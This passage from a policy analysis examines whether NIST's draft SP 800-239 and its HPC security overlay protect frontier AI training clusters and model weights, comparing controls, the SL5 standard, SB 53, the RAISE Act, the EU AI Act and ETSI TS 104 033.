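The draft also covers only access, management, computing and data storage. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. Guo and Tomlinson describe threats from suppliers and insiders, so a reader could wrongly assume that the draft covers those areas. A state that can't get in over the network may bribe an employee, tamper with a delivery or attack the cooling system. Linwei Ding's theft from Google was the kind of personnel problem that NIST has yet to address for AI data centres.

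This division of work makes sense if the other guidance is published. Until then, an operator who followed every recommendation in SP 800-239 would still have no NIST guidance for AI data centres on some of the attack routes that most worried RAND's experts.

NIST took comments on the draft from 27 July to 25 September 2026 and appears not to have published a later version. Guo and Tomlinson intend the document as the basis for security guidelines that have yet to be written. The HPC overlay took a year to go from draft to final text. At the same pace, SP 800-239 would be final in the summer of 2027, and the guidelines would come after that.

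### Is a moderate baseline strong enough?

The moderate baseline would probably be the wrong starting point for a frontier developer under NIST's own method. If a stolen model could help someone cause mass casualties, as developers' safety policies assume of some future models, the need to keep it confidential would alone give the whole cluster a high rating.

This is not a fault in the overlay, because NIST describes it as a foundation that organisations can customise further, and most of the machines its writers run hold nothing comparable to frontier weights. But compliance with the overlay is not evidence that a frontier cluster is secure.

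Choosing the high baseline would not be enough, because organisations choose among NIST's three security baselines by the harm a failure would cause, regardless of who is attacking. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* lists insider threats and advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a system for a long time) among the situations the baselines do not address. These are the attackers who worry frontier developers most, and NIST expects organisations that face them to add further controls.

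The full SP 800-53 catalogue contains many suitable controls, but the baselines leave some of them out.

| Control | What it requires | In the moderate baseline | In the high baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2(12) | Monitoring accounts for unusual use | No | Yes |
| SI-7(15) | Checking signatures on software before installing it | No | Yes |
| SR-9 | A programme to resist and detect tampering with equipment | No | Yes |
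| AC-3(2) | Approval by two people for chosen actions | No | No |
| SC-7(10) | Preventing exfiltration and testing whether it is possible | No | No |
| PE-19 | Protection against leaks through stray signals | No | No |

The last three rows cover two-person approval, egress limits and radio shielding, all of which are important for protecting weights, according to RAND or the SL5 standard. An operator could implement the whole high baseline without having any of them.

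The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 from a wider survey. It compared widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 audit framework, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. Its main finding was that none of the most common standards was designed for such a data centre, although many of their controls still apply.

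Some of the gaps the foundation identified also affect HPC systems. Ordinary network defence inspects traffic at the border between a data centre and the outside world, but most traffic in a training cluster flows between accelerators, where there is nowhere to inspect it. Detection tools that work in an office can't keep up with that volume, and an operator who stops a run to investigate loses expensive computing time. The HPC overlay already describes most of these difficulties, but it mostly deals with them by relaxing the rule, which leaves internal traffic poorly monitored in both kinds of system.

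Other gaps are specific to AI. Existing standards don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and they lack a common vocabulary for events such as checkpoint manipulation. The foundation also finds that data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against stray signals unless the work is classified.

Its interim advice is to start from the high baseline and record where accelerator networks need substitutes for the usual controls. Operators should treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and the management network as "Tier-0", a label for systems whose capture would give an attacker control of everything else. They should also prepare responses to weight theft, checkpoint poisoning and tampering with training data. This advice is a better starting point than the HPC overlay, but it has the same gaps as the high baseline unless the developer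 adds controls from outside that baseline.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the voluntary standard that confines weights to enclaves with a cap on outgoing data. It is designed for a much stronger attacker but is still an overlay on SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for using an overlay. Organisations with high security needs already use the SP 800-53 catalogue and have tested it in practice. Those that follow it can adopt an addition more easily than a new framework. An overlay also shows exactly where SL5 departs from existing rules.

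Their approach suggests that the structure and vocabulary of NIST's catalogue suit frontier AI, even if the moderate baseline does not. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. They plan to map SL5's requirements to several sets of rules, including the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

Even the SP 800-53 catalogue has no direct equivalent to the construction standards for intelligence agencies' secure rooms, so Thiergart and colleagues took their construction rules from those standards. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, and they ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Guo and Tomlinson, by contrast, treat training across sites as an established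 practice with risks to manage.

The two groups also consulted different people. The HPC overlay had no listed author from an AI developer, while Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, though they note that this does not imply endorsement. Their task force exists to make SL5 achievable, so it was unlikely to conclude that a lower level was enough.

### A common floor

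A defender of the moderate baseline could reply that it is worth adopting even if it doesn't stop the most capable states. Most intruders use ordinary methods. The ShadowRay attackers found clusters with no access control, and the 2020 intruders used stolen keys. The baseline's rules on authentication, scanning and updates address these problems, and a shared minimum standard would let customers and insurers compare companies that now choose their own safeguards.

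This is a good reason to adopt the baseline, but it does little to stop the most damaging attacks. Suppose a developer faces 1,000 attempted intrusions in a year, ten of them by states, and the baseline stops 95% of the ordinary attempts and 20% of the state ones. It would stop about 94% of all attempts, yet eight of the ten state attempts, which could do the most harm, would succeed. These figures are invented, but the pattern is likely because a state can choose a method that the baseline doesn't cover.

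Baseline security still helps indirectly against state attackers. If basic flaws are rare, a state has to use a zero-day or recruit an insider, and it can't do that against every target. Defenders also have fewer minor intrusions to deal with and more time for the serious ones. A university or start-up that fine-tunes public models may need little more than the baseline. A frontier developer needs the baseline plus much stronger protection for its model weights.

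### Does the guidance reach frontier developers?

NIST can't require a private company to follow its HPC guidance. Some other rules do bind frontier developers, but they include much less detail about how to secure a cluster.

| Instrument | Status | Who has to follow it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's HPC overlay | Final since May 2026 | No private company, unless a contract says so | A moderate baseline adapted to HPC |
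| Draft SP 800-239 | Comments closed in September 2026 | Nobody | Analysis and basic recommendations |
| AI Action Plan | Federal policy since July 2025 | It directs agencies, not companies | New standards for high-security AI data centres |
| Federal procurement and FedRAMP | Binding through contracts | Companies that sell to agencies | SP 800-53 controls on the systems concerned |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | A published plan that covers the security of unreleased weights |
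| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign it | A security goal and safeguards to meet it |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | Nobody directly | Security functions for AI computing platforms |

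NIST's current work on AI data centres originated in the White House's AI Action Plan. The plan calls for new standards in a passage about military and intelligence data centres, which are meant to resist the most determined and capable states. Guo and Tomlinson cite that call, but they write about AI data centres generally and start from guidance built on the moderate baseline. The plan therefore set a more demanding goal than they have so far attempted in their draft.

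NIST's guidance is most likely to become binding through contracts. In an alert published by Mondaq, the law firm Wiley says that agencies may write a final SP 800-239 into procurement requirements. Wiley advises companies on such rules and so benefits when they take them seriously, but agencies have already done this with SP 800-53 and NIST's supply chain guidance. Wiley also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners but focuses mostly on operators.

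If a developer sells agencies access to a finished model, the government's approval applies to the service that runs the model. The cluster that trained it may be in a different building and outside the assessment. To protect the weights, an agency would have to extend its contract requirements to the training cluster, and to the cloud company if the developer rents it.

The Genesis Mission could bring HPC and frontier AI computing closer together. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI research, and the department has signed agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. NIST signed a memorandum with the department's Office of Science in August 2026 to advance AI work under the mission, according to ExecutiveGov. Ian Lee, who co-wrote the overlay, argues in SamSearch's *NIST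 Introduces Cybersecurity Framework for High-Performance Computing* that linking 17 national laboratories with private partners makes the security gap more prominent.

Lee has a point, because a weakly protected partner could give an intruder a route into a laboratory. But he works for ShorePoint, which sells security services to the government and would benefit from more demand for them. The laboratories can impose federal rules on anyone who connects to their machines, but this authority doesn't extend to a training cluster that a partner keeps separate.

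SamSearch goes too far when it says that the new NIST guidelines "require alignment" from vendors. They create no such duty by themselves.

State laws regulate developers directly. SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. They must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards. The law sets no minimum level of security, but a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

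This gives voluntary guidance a second way to become binding. If a developer wrote in its framework that it follows NIST's overlay, California could penalise it for not following it. The same rule gives a cautious company a reason to promise little and describe its safeguards vaguely.

New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fast reporting could help other developers protect themselves, provided the victim notices the intrusion and the law counts it as an incident.

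The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duty because it explicitly covers physical infrastructure. The duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act does not define adequate security, but the code of practice adds some detail. Signatories agree to state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that aren't states. The code's recommended safeguards include encryption, a register of every place where weights are stored, and limits on how much data an interface can release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act.

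Of these texts, TS 104 033 from ETSI, a European standards body, is the most specific about the computing platform. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it prohibits remote access to root accounts and calls for platforms to support secure boot and isolation between users of an accelerator. It also covers matters that the HPC overlay omits, such as detecting attacks on inference and resuming training after a cyberattack. A "model bill of materials" would provide a verifiable record of how a developer built and trained a model, which could help investigate suspected tampering.

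Those requirements fit AI clusters better than a general HPC guide does. But Help Net Security describes functions that a platform should have, which an operator may not use well. No law described here requires frontier developers to follow the specification.

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models.

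The premise that the HPC guidance applies to frontier AI developers is weak in the United States, where most of them are based. The binding laws there mainly require developers to have a security plan and follow it, and let the companies decide how much security is enough.

### Three controls on one developer's cluster

Suppose a developer owns a cluster of 20,000 GPUs, employs everyone who uses it, and is training a model with one trillion parameters. The developer's security team considers three controls from the draft overlay.

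**AC-17(4), on access to the management zone, carries over unchanged.** Guo and colleagues ask for separate paths for administrators and users, which works the same way whether the users belong to 50 universities or one company. This agrees with the Foundation for American Innovation's advice to treat the management network as Tier-0. The draft allows either physically separate networks or virtual ones that share switches, and a developer worried about attacks by states should choose physically separate ones.

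**SI-7, the control for software and information integrity, needs strengthening.** The draft overlay excludes whatever users install or manage themselves, which is reasonable at a research centre. On the developer's cluster, that includes the training code, training data and checkpoints, which a saboteur would most want to change. Unlike a research centre, the company knows what these should contain, because its own staff made or approved them.

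The developer doesn't need to check its whole parallel file system regularly, which Guo and colleagues rightly say nobody can do. The weights in one checkpoint take up 2 TB, or 0.02% of a 10-petabyte file system. The developer could require signatures on the training code and hash the approved data and each checkpoint, without applying these checks to researchers' experimental files.

**The guidance for CP-1, the disaster recovery policy, is good advice for weather simulations but fits frontier AI compute poorly.** Guo and colleagues observe that intermediate results on an HPC system often change and have little inherent value. They suggest that a recovery plan focus on rebuilding the system, reloading users' data from outside sources and training users to copy their results promptly to external archives.

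For the developer, the intermediate results are checkpoints, and the final result is the model. An engineer who followed the advice to promptly copy results to an external archive would be moving the model's weights out of the most closely guarded part of the company's network.

The developer still needs backups, since a disk failure or a saboteur could destroy weeks of work. It has to weigh that risk against the risk of theft, which the overlay's discussion of backups barely covers. Its policy should set how many checkpoints to keep, require that backups stay inside the protected area where the training account can't change them, and name the people who may restore them. It also needs a plan for a stolen checkpoint, because restoring a backup does nothing about the copy the thief already has. That plan should start with how to find out which versions the intruder could read.
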